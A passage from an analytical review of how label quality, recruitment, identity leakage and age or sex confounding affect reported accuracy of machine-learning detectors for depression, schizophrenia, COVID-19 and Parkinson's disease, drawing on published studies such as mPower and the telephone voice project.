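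The PHQ-9 is a nearly identical questionnaire with one more question, about thoughts of self-harm. Leaving that question out has only a minor effect on the score, according to *Excess Burden of Depression among HIV-Infected Persons Receiving Medical Care*. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a meta-analysis by Negeri and colleagues that compared the PHQ-9 with semi-structured diagnostic interviews. At a cut-off of 10, the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity and a specificity of 85 percent.

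If these figures apply to the extended dataset, about 35 of its 275 participants had major depression, and the questionnaire flagged 30 of them. It also flagged about 36 people without major depression, so more than half of the "depressed" labels would be wrong, judged by interview. About five of the 209 people labelled as not depressed would have the condition.

If the errors were independent, a perfect detector of major depression would have an AUC of only about 0.71 on these labels. A real model could score higher, because people who report many symptoms may sound depressed without meeting the criteria for major depression.

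The share of positive screening results that are correct depends on who fills in the questionnaire. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* pools 100 studies, in which 10 percent of 44,503 participants had major depression. At that rate, if sensitivity and specificity were both 85 percent, 39 percent of positive results would be correct. *PHQ-9 and PHQ-2 for Screening Depression in Chinese Rural Elderly* reports that 53 percent were correct among older people in rural China, where specificity was higher.

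Some recent studies describe the label more carefully. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) calls its task depression screening because the labels are self-reported scores. It also excludes one interview whose recorded label contradicted the participant's questionnaire score.

*Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) compares participants' questionnaire scores with what they said in their interviews. Rescoring the symptoms from the interviews would move only 6 of the 189 participants across the cut-off. This is weak support for the labels, because the annotators used the participants' questionnaire answers as a reference. The comparison also does not test whether a clinician would diagnose depression.

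Even when clinicians rate patients, the label can depend on the cut-off chosen. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) evaluates models on one dataset, PDCH, with three cut-offs on the Hamilton scale, which clinicians use to rate depression. A patient who scores 12 counts as depressed with a cut-off of 8, but not with a cut-off of 17 or 24.

Diagnostic interviews also vary in structure. In a semi-structured interview, a clinician can ask extra questions and use their own judgement (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2018, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*). In a fully structured interview, an interviewer without clinical training reads a script. This may give more consistent answers but be less accurate for major depression.

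### Diagnoses that people disclose on social media

Researchers can easily collect self-reported diagnoses from social media by searching for posts such as "I was diagnosed with depression". One Reddit dataset built this way has 9,921 users with a disclosed depression diagnosis and 107,316 controls, according to *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025).

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested whether models trained on labelled Twitter users recognise patients with clinically diagnosed schizophrenia. They trained four models on the same kinds of features: common words and phrases, plus measures of emotion and writing style. They trained three of the models on Twitter users whom they had labelled in different ways. They trained the fourth on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed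 using a structured interview and standard criteria, and on healthy volunteers whom researchers had screened for psychiatric disorders.

The researchers first tested each model on the kind of data it was trained on. They then tested all four on the same 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers, whose posts they had kept out of training.

| People labelled as having schizophrenia in training | Number | AUC on similar data | AUC on clinical test group |
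|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a schizophrenia support organisation | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Users who wrote that they had been diagnosed | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Users whose disclosure psychiatrists judged genuine | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Patients with a clinical diagnosis | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained on followers of a support organisation scored highest on its own data but did worst on patients. Those followers include relatives, clinicians and charities, and the model learned to recognise people who discuss mental health. Words such as "illness" and "stigma" counted towards schizophrenia, but the patients rarely used them. One healthy volunteer was flagged after joking about being mentally ill. The model trained on disclosures that psychiatrists had checked classed a patient who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies as healthy.

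Independent label errors cannot explain these results. If they were the cause, the model trained on disclosed diagnoses should have scored higher on the patients, but its AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.38. Either the people who disclose a diagnosis in public must differ from the patients in ways that affect the model's predictions, or the test must differ in some other way.

The platforms also differed. The first three models learned from public Twitter accounts, whereas 99 percent of the clinical group's posts came from Facebook, often from private accounts. Ernala and colleagues argue that the language on the two sites was equivalent, because a similarity measure gave 0.98 for the patients and 0.84 for the healthy volunteers, where 1 is the maximum. But the same measure also gave 0.98 between the disclosed-diagnosis data and the patients' posts, and the model trained on that data still failed.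 A high similarity score therefore does not rule out an effect of the platform. The fourth model had the advantage of learning from the same mixture of sites as the test.

The test group was also very small. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the AUC of 0.38 is about 0.15 to 0.61, so that model may have performed no better than chance. The interval for the patient-trained model is about 0.67 to 0.97. The gap between these two models is probably real, but the improvement from 0.38 to 0.51 after psychiatrists checked the disclosures could easily be due to chance.

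*How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) still uses disclosed diagnoses for eight conditions on Reddit, but cautions against treating the posts as a substitute for clinical status and cites the result of Ernala and colleagues. In *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist instead labeled individual sentences in Reddit posts for the nine symptoms of depression in the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. These labels describe more precisely what a post expresses, but the psychologist did not examine the person who wrote it.

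### Laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 and the sound of a cough

Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 papers published by July 2022 on detecting COVID-19 from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech. Of these, 44 reported an AUC, or a similar measure called F1, above 0.90.

Most of the public datasets relied at least partly on self-reported infections. Coppock and colleagues wanted more reliable labels, so they invited people who had just had a PCR test, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material. Volunteers recorded a sentence, coughs and heavy breaths at home, and the researchers took the test results from official records. The final dataset had 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive.

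The next table compares its results with three other datasets listed in the 2022 preprint by Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues.

| Dataset | Source of the label | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Sounds | Self-report | 0.71 |
| Coswara | Self-report | 0.85 |
| CoughDetect | PCR for everyone | 0.99 |
| UK study, random test group | PCR for everyone | 0.846 |
| UK study, matched test group | PCR for everyone | 0.619 |

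The last two rows have the same kind of label, and the gap between them comes from recruitment. Many volunteers came from the national Test and Trace service, where most people took a test because they had symptoms. Others came from REACT, a survey that tested a random sample of the population, most of whom were well. As a result, 96 percent of the infected participants had at least one symptom, compared with 27 percent of the uninfected.

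A rule that classifies everyone with a symptom as infected would have an AUC of 0.85 in this sample, almost exactly the audio model's score. A model could therefore score well by detecting that someone sounded ill, without detecting anything specific to COVID-19.

To remove this advantage, the researchers built a test group of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each for every combination of age band, gender, recruitment route and main symptoms. The best audio model had an AUC of 0.619 on this group, while the same trained model had an AUC of 0.800 on an unmatched group. For a single cough, the AUC on the matched group was 0.561, close to chance.

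Some of the remaining accuracy may come from differences that the researchers did not measure, such as background noise or unreported symptoms. They tried to separate the influence of these differences from any effect of the virus, but consider the results inconclusive.

Matching tests whether the voice carries information beyond the symptoms, not how well the tool would perform in practice, where infected people have more symptoms. The researchers therefore simulated a general population in which 65 percent of infected and 20 percent of uninfected people had symptoms. The audio model's AUC was 0.733, while a model using only symptoms and basic personal details reached 0.757. Combining them gave 0.787, so the recordings added a little to the questionnaire.

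The preprint also reports a test on COVID-19 Sounds, a dataset in which participants reported their own infection status. The audio model had an AUC of 0.68 on coughs, compared with 0.81 for a model based on symptoms. Of the infected participants, 84 percent had symptoms, compared with 49 percent of the uninfected, so predicting infection for anyone with symptoms would also give an AUC of about 0.68.

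The smaller difference in symptoms probably explains much of the lower audio score in COVID-19 Sounds. Wrong self-reports would also lower the score, and comparing two separate datasets cannot show how much each factor contributed. Measuring that would require scoring the same recordings against both self-reports and laboratory results.

Some self-reported COVID-19 labels are also very loose. *WavRx* (2024) notes that some COVID-19 Sounds participants had not had a PCR test and gave answers such as "I think never had COVID-19", so it uses the recordings to detect respiratory symptoms instead of infection. In contrast, *CoughViT* (2025) tests its model on 965 people from Coswara, 172 of whom reported COVID-19 or similar symptoms. When symptoms are enough for a positive label, a model that detects a bad cough is counted as correct even if the person isn't infected.

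Later models often combine labels of different quality. *RespiraMFM* (2026) uses the UK recordings alongside Coswara and COUGHVID, a large crowdsourced collection. *CoughSense* (2026) pools self-reported cases from Coswara with COUGHVID recordings that it describes as PCR-confirmed, although the UK preprint lists COUGHVID's labels as self-reports and clinicians' annotations. If recordings of infected and uninfected people come from sources with different microphones or patients, a model can also learn to recognise the source.

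### The effects that recur

Better test labels lower the score when a model and the original labels miss the same cases. This happened in the eye study, where the score fell slightly, by at most 0.018, and the corrected labels also made real improvements easier to see. Scores rose in the knee X-ray experiment, but its new labels also left out the unclear images.

In the COVID-19 research, recruitment raised the models' scores, and its effect was larger than that of label errors. Laboratory tests did not prevent this, because infected and uninfected volunteers still differed in how they came to be tested. The schizophrenia models had a similar problem, because people who talk about a diagnosis online differ from patients in a clinic, and a model can learn that difference instead of the disease.

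Voice studies of Parkinson's can have both wrong labels and poorly matched groups. A neurologist's examination would correct some of the labels, but it would not make patients from a specialist clinic comparable with healthy volunteers.

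## Voice studies that relied on self-reported Parkinson's

Researchers have reported accuracies from 53 to 86 percent for detecting Parkinson's from mPower's voice recordings. They all took their labels from the same survey, so label errors can explain little of that gap. Most of it comes from how they split the recordings between training and testing, and from which controls they compared with the patients. Two other projects, one by telephone and one on the web, also relied at least partly on self-reported diagnoses.

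### mPower

Any adult in the United States who owned a recent iPhone and could read and write English could join mPower, with or without Parkinson's. Participants consented in the app after passing a five-question quiz. Bot and colleagues hoped to use phones to track symptoms from day to day, because a typical patient sees a doctor only every four to six months.

Of the 6,805 people who completed the enrolment survey in the first six months, 1,087 reported a professional diagnosis of Parkinson's and 5,581 reported none. The voice task produced 65,022 recordings, about 11 per person on average, though a few people made more than 100. Bot and colleagues warn that the survey answers contain occasional typing errors and may be inconsistent.

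Wroge and colleagues obtained one of the best-known results from these recordings. They counted anyone without a professional diagnosis as a control and left out recordings patients made after taking their medication, because the drug might hide the effects of the disease. They then removed background noise, calculated 1,200 measures of each sound and trained six kinds of model. The best one, which combines many small decision trees, had an accuracy of 86 percent and an AUC of 0.924, and flagged 73 percent of the patients' recordings. Wroge and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are self-reported and expect better benchmarks, such as dopamine transporter scans, to lead to better models.

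*Remote smartphone monitoring of Parkinson's disease* analysed 960 mPower participants who had completed at least five assessments of finger tapping, walking, voice or memory. Their performance predicted self-reported Parkinson's with an AUC of 0.8, and tapping contributed more than voice or the other tasks.

### The Parkinson's Voice Initiative

The Parkinson's Voice Initiative collected voice recordings over ordinary telephones. It advertised phone numbers in seven countries, and an automated system asked callers for their age, sex and whether they had Parkinson's. Callers then said "aaah" twice, as steadily and for as long as they could. The call took about three minutes.

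Arora, Baghai-Ravary and Tsanas (2019), in *Developing a large scale population screening tool*, analysed 18,080 recordings from 1,483 patients and 8,300 controls. They calculated 307 measures of each recording, including jitter, shimmer and noise, and trained a random forest on the most informative ones. The random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote on the answer, had a sensitivity of 64.9 percent and a specificity of 68.0 percent, compared with 50 percent each for random guessing.

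The researchers treated the callers' answers as the gold standard, although these labels are probably weaker than mPower's. The 2019 paper says that callers reported whether they had a formal clinical diagnosis, but a later paper on the project gives the question as "Do you have Parkinson's disease?" Someone who had diagnosed themselves could honestly answer yes to that. Software also had to recognise the spoken answers, and the researchers checked by hand only where it was less than 90 percent accurate. Controls far outnumbered patients, so if the software misheard one control in 100 as saying yes, it would add about 83 false patients to the 1,483. Callers with essential tremor were told to answer no, so the controls included some people whose condition resembles Parkinson's.

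The later paper, *Assessing Parkinson's Disease at Scale Using Telephone-Recorded Speech* (Arora and Tsanas, 2021), covers only callers from the United States, with 1,078 patients and 5,453 controls. Arora and Tsanas developed their model on 1,500 recordings drawn at random from each group. It reached a sensitivity of 67.43 percent and a specificity of 67.25 percent. On the remaining 8,942 recordings, the figures were 65.09 and 67.49 percent. Only 487 of those recordings came from patients. The model flagged about 317 of these and about 2,750 recordings from controls, so roughly one flag in ten was correct.

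Earlier work by some of the same researchers reported about 98 percent accuracy with laboratory recordings and patients diagnosed by experts. Arora and Tsanas attribute the drop to background noise, different phones and the telephone network, which removes the high frequencies that some of their best measures rely on. They add that unexamined participants may have had other voice problems, which could also have contributed.

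Wrong labels alone could not have caused a drop of that size. Label errors that are independent of the tool's errors bring its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) closer to chance, just as they do its AUC. If 16 percent of the patient labels and 1 percent of the control labels were wrong, correcting them would raise the US result from 67 to about 71 percent. For wrong labels to lower a tool's result from 98 to 67 percent, nearly two-thirds of the patient labels would have to be wrong.

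### The Rochester web test

Researchers at the University of Rochester asked people to read aloud instead of holding a vowel. Participants recorded themselves on a website saying "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and one more sentence about the same animals. In *Detecting Parkinson Disease Using a Web-Based Speech Task*, Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2021) analysed one recording each from 262 people with Parkinson's and 464 without. All but 54 took part from home.

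The researchers tested each person with a model trained on the other 725. The best AUC was 0.753, and the best accuracy was 74 percent, compared with 64 percent for answering "no Parkinson's" every time.

The paper's abstract refers to "self-reported PD", but its discussion says that all the patients' diagnoses had been clinically verified. Only the controls were unverified, having answered "no" when the website asked whether they had been diagnosed. Rahman and colleagues estimate that at most 1 percent of the controls, or about five people, had undiagnosed Parkinson's, and they consider the labels generally reliable. If the discussion is right, the result does not show how well a model does when the patients' labels are also self-reported.

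Recruitment is a larger concern, because the patients came from local clinics and support groups while the controls came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The patients averaged 65.9 years old and the controls 58.0, and 38.5 percent of the patients were women, compared with 64.6 percent of the controls. From these figures, sex alone would separate the groups with an AUC of about 0.63, and age alone with an AUC of about 0.68 if the ages were roughly normally distributed.

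Rahman and colleagues tested whether the model depended on differences in age and sex. A model limited to people over 50 did as well as the original, with an AUC of up to 0.755. Models trained on one sex reached 0.795 for men and 0.717 for women, so the original result does not come from recognising sex alone. These tests do not rule out an effect of age, because patients over 50 may still be older than controls over 50. They also cannot account for differences between people recruited through a clinic and people who do paid tasks online.

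### Recordings of one person in training and test data

The Rochester dataset has one recording per person, so its model could not benefit from training on the speakers it was tested on. But mPower participants often recorded themselves dozens of times. If researchers split those recordings at random, the same person ends up in both the training and test data. This allows identity leakage, in which a model learns to associate a particular voice, phone and room with the patient label and then classifies that person's other recordings correctly without detecting any sign of disease.

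Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, devised a way to measure it:

1. Shuffle the labels between people, so that each person gets a random label on all of their recordings.
2. Divide the recordings at random, then train and test a model on the shuffled labels.
3. Repeat this many times and look at the typical AUC.

The shuffled labels are unrelated to Parkinson's, so a model that could only detect the disease would score about 0.5. Any score consistently above that comes from recognising people. Comparing the shuffled scores with the score on the real labels shows whether the model has also learned anything about the disease.

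*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) reported results for mPower. The first test used 11 patients and 11 controls, all men matched by age, who had each made at least 100 voice recordings. With shuffled labels, the typical AUC was 0.95. The AUC with the real labels fell in the middle of the shuffled scores, so the model was mostly recognising speakers and had learned little or nothing about Parkinson's. The shuffled scores were lower with 42 people and lower again with 240, because individuals are harder to tell apart in a larger group, but they stayed above 0.5.

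The usual remedy is to put all of a person's recordings in either the training data or the test data. Little and colleagues argued that this can make the score too low, because when people vary a lot, the training set may contain nobody similar to a given test participant. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of this problem in mPower, but concluded that it could not by itself explain the gap between splitting by person and splitting by recording, and that recruiting more people reduces it. They recommend splitting by person, which suits a diagnostic tool better because the person who uses it will normally be new to the model.

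Dividing the data by recording is a common mistake. Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite a review by Saeb and colleagues in which 28 of 62 papers that used repeated measurements for diagnosis had done this.

Leakage is probably a smaller problem in the telephone project, which had thousands of callers and only about two recordings from each. Arora and Tsanas say they picked recordings at random but do not mention keeping each caller's recordings together. If they did not, about two-thirds of the patient recordings in their final test came from callers whose other recording was used to develop the model. Even so, sensitivity was slightly lower in that test than during development, which suggests that the model gained little from the overlap.

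### Older patients and younger controls

Parkinson's becomes more common with age, but anyone curious about an app can sign up as a control. *Longitudinal voice biomarker trajectory modelling for Parkinson's disease severity* (Johnson and Logeswari, 2026) analysed the mPower cohort, in which patients averaged 65.4 years old and controls 51.2. A model can therefore score well on this data by detecting older voices.

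The age gap was similar in the US telephone cohort, at 62.7 years for patients and 49.2 for controls. If the ages were roughly normally distributed, a rule that flagged every caller over 54, regardless of voice, would have a sensitivity of about 76 percent and a specificity of about 62 percent. The average of the two is 69 percent, slightly better than the voice model's 67 percent.

The seven-country paper reports that the patients were older on average but that a statistical test did not detect a difference between the two age distributions. That result is hard to reconcile with the US data, which make up about two-thirds of the recordings and show an age gap about 30 times its standard error. Arora and colleagues also compared their most informative voice measures with age among the controls, and concluded that the measures might help assess presbyphonia, the ageing of the voice. Because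 the patients were older, measures that track ageing would help separate them from the controls even if Parkinson's had no effect on the voice.

Brenner, van Alen and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Parkinson's Disease from Voice*, measured the effects of identity leakage and age skew on the same mPower recordings. They first divided the recordings at random, and then by person. They then removed recordings until the two groups were similar in size, age and sex. Because this left less data, they also removed the same share of recordings at random for comparison. The table gives the range of accuracy across four sets of sound measures with the same type of model.

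| Data used | How the researchers divided it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings | At random | 77–83% |
| All recordings | By person | 65–71% |
| Half, chosen at random | By person | 65–70% |
| Half, balanced by group, age and sex | By person | 58–63% |
| A fifth, chosen at random | By person | 64–68% |
| A fifth, balanced by group, age and sex | By person | 53–57% |

Keeping each person's recordings together lowered accuracy by about 11 or 12 percentage points. Balancing the groups lowered it by another 7 to 12, compared with random samples of the same size. Part of the second drop may come from equalising the numbers of patients and controls, because a model can gain accuracy in an unequal dataset by favouring the larger group. After both corrections, accuracy was only slightly better than guessing.

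Goñi, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Smartphone-based digital biomarkers for Parkinson's disease in a remotely-administered setting*, reached a similar result with a different method. After they accounted for age, sex and other illnesses, balanced accuracy was 53 percent for the voice task, 67 percent for tapping and 73 percent for all the tasks together.

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *PhoneMD*, limited their mPower analysis to people aged 45 or over and, for the voice task, to recordings made off medication. They kept all of a person's recordings in the same data split. The best voice model had an AUC of only 0.56 on single recordings, while a model given only age and sex had an AUC of 0.74. Combining the voice, walking, tapping and memory tests over time gave an AUC of about 0.71 without age and sex, and 0.85 with them. The phone tests therefore added information, but the voice recordings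 contributed little on their own.

The score of 0.56 may understate what the recordings contain. To save computing time, Schwab and Karlen kept only one in 20 sound samples for that model, which removes all frequencies above about 1,100 hertz, including much of the noise in a breathy voice. But they also chose the best of 35 versions of the model using the same people on whom they report the score, which would tend to inflate it.

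*A mobile-assisted voice condition analysis system for Parkinson's disease* reports the one clearly better result, an accuracy of 71 percent and an AUC of 0.756 on a matched subset of mPower. The scores varied widely between repeated tests, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 for both. Researchers have not settled how much a held vowel in mPower reveals once the groups are comparable, but the evidence from Brenner, Goñi, Schwab and their colleagues suggests it reveals little.

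Correcting the label errors would not raise these scores much. If 16 percent of the patient labels and 1 percent of the control labels were wrong, and the errors were independent, a balanced accuracy of 57 percent would rise to only about 58 percent with correct labels.

### The claim to be more accurate than clinicians

Wroge and colleagues write in their abstract that their model's peak accuracy of 85 percent exceeds that of clinicians. The argument has three premises, and the paper leaves the last one unstated:

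1. The model gave the right answer 85 percent of the time.
2. Doctors' diagnoses are right between 74 and 84 percent of the time, according to the 2016 meta-analysis of autopsy studies.
3. The two sets of figures measure the same thing in similar people.

The clinicians' figures are reasonable but uncertain averages. The model's 85 percent is probably too high. Wroge and colleagues trained on 90 percent of the data and tested on the other 10 percent, and do not mention keeping each person's recordings in the same part. Brenner and colleagues used the same family of sound measures and the same type of model as a Wroge model that had scored 85 percent. They got 83 percent when they divided the recordings at random, but 71 percent when they divided them by person, which is below the whole range for clinicians.

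The comparison wrongly assumes that the clinicians and the model were scored the same way. The clinicians' diagnoses were checked against a pathologist's examination of the brain, while the model's outputs were checked against participants' survey answers, which usually report what a clinician told them. If the clinicians' diagnoses were also checked against patients' reports of them, they would be right almost every time.

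The people in the two kinds of study also differed. Clinicians in the autopsy studies mostly had to distinguish Parkinson's from diseases that resemble it. Judging from the model's published accuracy, precision and recall, about 65 percent of its recordings came from controls, most of whom were presumably healthy. A program that always answered "no Parkinson's" would therefore have been right on about 65 percent of the recordings. Wroge and colleagues say that their model cannot distinguish Parkinson's from similar disorders.

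A model can be more accurate than the labels used to test it, but only if enough of those labels are wrong. A model that scores 85 percent accuracy on 1,000 recordings disagrees with 150 of the labels, and in each disagreement either the model or the label is right. The other 850 recordings affect both accuracies equally, because the model and the label are either both right or both wrong. To be more accurate than the labels, the model must be right in at least 76 of the 150 disagreements, so at least 76 labels must be wrong.

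If 16 percent of the patient labels and 1 percent of the control labels were wrong, only about 63 labels would be wrong. Even a model that classified all of those people correctly would still be wrong 87 times, more often than the labels. If a quarter of the patient labels were wrong, which is about the error rate of non-specialists, about 94 labels would be wrong, and the model would have to classify four out of five of those people correctly to match the labels' accuracy. Many of them would have another disease that affects the voice, so a voice model would be likely to label them as having Parkinson's too. The study doesn't test whether the model could tell them apart from people with Parkinson's.

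The paper's discussion is more cautious than its abstract. It states that "The algorithm's performance here is limited to that of the clinician" and presents the voice analysis as a way to validate a clinician's diagnosis. This weaker claim fits the evidence better, although the model's accuracy on new people would still need to be established.

### The case for asking participants

Researchers who use self-reported labels know that the labels contain errors, but argue that examining everyone would defeat the purpose of their projects. Arora and Tsanas want a screening tool that works on any telephone at practically no cost. They note that high-end smartphones would make better recordings, but the resulting tool would exclude people who cannot afford one. They describe their work as an attempt to "democratize access" and accept some loss of data quality to do so. Requiring a neurologist's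 examination would also add costs that poor and remote areas may not be able to afford.

Rahman and colleagues emphasise the shortage of specialists. India had about 1,200 neurologists for 1.3 billion people in 2013, and Africa has more than 3.3 million people per neurologist. They estimate that a fifth of people with Parkinson's are undiagnosed. Reading a sentence aloud requires no training, and they imagine software for voice assistants or video calls that could suggest seeing a neurologist. Bot and colleagues mainly valued frequent measurements from people who never had to visit a clinic, and a large dataset that other researchers could use.

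Relying on self-reported diagnoses makes it easier to enrol many people. Arora and colleagues analysed calls from 9,783 people, a number that a voice study could not easily have reached if it had examined every participant. Having many speakers weakens leakage and can compensate for independent errors in the training labels. It also lets researchers discard most of their controls to match the patients by age and still have a usable dataset, as Brenner and colleagues did.

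A cheap test still has to be accurate enough to help. If the US telephone model screened 10,000 people, 100 of whom had Parkinson's, it would flag about 67 of those 100 and about 3,240 people without the disease. About one flagged person in 50 would have Parkinson's. Each of the others would need an examination to rule it out, which is hardest to arrange where neurologists are scarce. Arora and Tsanas agree that the false positive rate is too high for clinical use, and suggest combining voice analysis with other tests, such as a smell test.

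Self-reported labels are also least informative in the places these researchers most want to reach. People who have never seen a doctor about their symptoms count as controls, and reported diagnoses may be less reliable, as they were in the Brazilian town of Veranópolis. The existing datasets contain little evidence on this. About 95 percent of the telephone recordings came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and about 2 percent from Argentina, Brazil and Mexico.

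## Voice studies with examined patients, and comparisons between the two kinds of data

Voice models usually score higher on patients whom a clinician has diagnosed than on people who report a diagnosis themselves. Wrong labels probably explain only a small part of that gap. The clinic datasets also differ from the app datasets in the speakers' ages, the microphones and the rooms. None of the studies that compare the two kinds of dataset tested a model on the same recordings with both kinds of label.

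### Who examined the speakers

Four clinic datasets recur in this research. For PC-GITA, 50 patients and 50 controls of similar age held vowels, read aloud and talked freely in a recording room at a hospital in Medellín, Colombia. NeuroVoz has about 110 speakers of Castilian Spanish, roughly half of them patients, who wore a headset microphone in a quiet room. The Quebec Parkinson Network used similar equipment to record 208 patients and a smaller group of controls. The Arkansas dataset consists of the voicemail recordings that Iyer and colleagues collected. They removed clips that were too short, which left 40 patients and 41 controls.

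*A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech* (Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports that every patient in PC-GITA and NeuroVoz had an official clinical diagnosis. It does not state who made the diagnoses or whether anyone examined the controls. In the Arkansas study, a neurologist examined the patients but not the controls.

The Arkansas controls therefore have the same kind of label as the mPower controls, and the examination improved only the patient labels. An examination would probably correct 5 to 16 of every 100 patient labels in mPower. By the AUC formula for independent errors, that many errors would lower a true AUC of 0.85 by 0.02 to 0.06. They would not be enough to explain a much larger gap between two datasets.

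### One method on Arkansas and mPower recordings

Rahmatallah, Kemp and colleagues ran the same method on both kinds of data in *Pre-trained convolutional neural networks identify Parkinson's disease from spectrogram images* (2025). They turned 1.5 seconds of each held "aaah" into a spectrogram, a picture of how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies over time. They then took a neural network already trained to classify photographs and trained new final layers to sort the spectrograms into patients and controls. For each dataset, they separately trained these layers on a random 70 percent of the people, tested on the rest, and averaged the AUC over 100 such splits.

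The team first cleaned the mPower data. They kept one good recording per person, which rules out identity leakage, and limited the sample to ages 50–70. They excluded people with conditions that affect the voice, patients who had just taken their medication, and anyone whose answers conflicted, such as a patient who took no Parkinson's drugs or a control who did. This left 188 patients and 210 controls, whose labels are probably more accurate than those in mPower as a whole.

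For comparison, the researchers also trained two simpler models on 23 standard voice measures, including jitter and shimmer.

| Method | AUC, Arkansas | AUC, mPower |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, frequencies spaced as the ear hears them | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Neural network, frequencies spaced evenly | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Random forest on 23 voice measures | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on 23 voice measures | 0.60 | 0.70 |

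Rahmatallah and colleagues acknowledge that self-reporting may have mislabelled some people. But if independent label errors alone had lowered the network's score from 0.85 to 0.58, the shares of wrong patient labels and wrong control labels would have to add up to about 0.77. Even a perfect tool would then score only about 0.61, but logistic regression scored 0.70 on the same people. If 16 percent of the patient labels and 1 percent of the control labels were wrong, the network's score would fall only to 0.79.

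Which dataset gives better results also depends on the method. Logistic regression did better on the self-reported mPower data, which would be hard to explain if label quality were the main difference. Some of that performance may come from differences in the speakers' sex rather than disease. In a random forest, the average and variability of the speaker's pitch were the most useful measures for mPower, where 83 percent of the controls were men, compared with 64 percent of the patients. Sex alone would give an AUC of about 0.59.

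Pitch was less useful in the Arkansas data, where high-order measures of the sound's frequency spectrum mattered most. The researchers attribute this to the telephone network, which weakens frequencies below about 300 hertz, including the basic pitch of the voice.

Age could explain much more of the network's advantage in Arkansas than in the mPower selection. The Arkansas patients averaged 66.6 years and the controls 47.9. If the ages were roughly normally distributed, age alone would separate the groups with an AUC of about 0.86, slightly above the network's 0.85. In the mPower selection, the averages were 61.1 and 57.6, and age alone would give an AUC of about 0.67.

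Iyer and colleagues, who first analysed the Arkansas recordings, argue that age did not influence their results. The patients' average pitch still differed from the controls' after adjusting for age, and none of the 23 voice measures correlated significantly with age. The simpler models' weak results lend this some support, since measures that tracked age closely should have separated these groups well. But the argument doesn't cover the network, which works from the whole spectrogram. Pitch is also an ambiguous sign of Parkinson's, because men's pitch tends to rise after about 50. In the Arkansas data, men with Parkinson's averaged 152 hertz, against 112 for the much younger control men. In mPower, where the ages were closer, the averages were 123 and 116.

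### The preprint's different scores

Rahmatallah's team released an earlier version of the study as a preprint in December 2024, and its results lead to a different conclusion. In *Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks Identify Parkinson’s Disease from Spectrogram Images* (Rahmatallah, Kemp and colleagues, 2024), the network's AUC was 0.97 on the Arkansas data and 0.95 on mPower, although the results table gives 0.94 for mPower. Both versions use the same 81 Arkansas and 398 mPower recordings, and only the network's scores changed, not those of the random forest or the logistic regression.

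| Step | Preprint, 2024 | Published article, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis window, evenly spaced frequencies | 1,024 samples, 75% overlap | 256 samples, 50% overlap |
| Analysis window, ear-based spacing | 512 samples, 90% overlap | 256 samples, 50% overlap |
| Part of each Arkansas recording used | Middle | Beginning |
| Layers added to the network | Normalisation, one dense layer, dropout, output | Normalisation, two dense layers, output |

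The published window settings are the ones Iyer and colleagues used in 2023, when they reported an AUC of 0.97 on the Arkansas recordings. Neither version explains why the network's scores fell.

The gap between examined and self-reporting patients was therefore at most 0.03 in one version and 0.27 in the other, although both used the same people and labels. Both versions conclude that the approach applies equally to smartphone recordings and voicemail, but the published AUC of 0.58 on mPower does not support that.

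Zhong and colleagues have since run the team's released code on two clinic datasets. On held vowels from NeuroVoz, it did best of the three methods they tried, but its AUC was only 0.53. They tested it on early-stage patients and used longer clips, so the result isn't a strict replication. Even so, the method did about as badly on clinically diagnosed patients as it had on mPower.

### Supervised recordings against home recordings

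To measure the effect of recording conditions, a team at the University of Extremadura in Spain recruited 30 members of a regional Parkinson's association for *A mobile-assisted voice condition analysis system for Parkinson's disease*. Each member had to have a definitive diagnosis and medical reports. The team added 30 controls of similar age and sex who had no diagnosis or symptoms. Everyone said "aaah" three times into the same phone, in the same quiet room, under supervision. The team then picked 60 people from mPower with the same mix of patients and controls and of men and women, and with similar ages and estimated disease stages.

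The best of six models had an AUC of 0.98 on the supervised recordings and 0.76 on mPower. Independent label errors could explain this gap only if nearly half of the mPower patients did not have Parkinson's. The team did find signs of unreliable labels, including people whose recordings appeared in mPower both as Parkinson's and as healthy. mPower also contains faulty recordings that most users would have rejected if they had played them back.

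For each model, the team had chosen a small set of voice measures that worked well on one dataset, and they next tried that set, with the same model settings, on the other. The measures chosen on the supervised recordings gave AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on mPower, and those chosen on mPower gave AUCs between 0.54 and 0.69 on the supervised recordings. The best AUC on the supervised recordings had been 0.98 with the same voices and labels, so changing the measures and settings lowered it by 0.29.

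Two explanations fit this result. The team suggests that different rooms and phones may preserve different signs of the disease. The team also seems to have chosen the measures using all 60 people before dividing them into training and test groups. That would tailor the measures to the test speakers and make the original scores too high, especially with so few people.

### An app whose users partly had an examination

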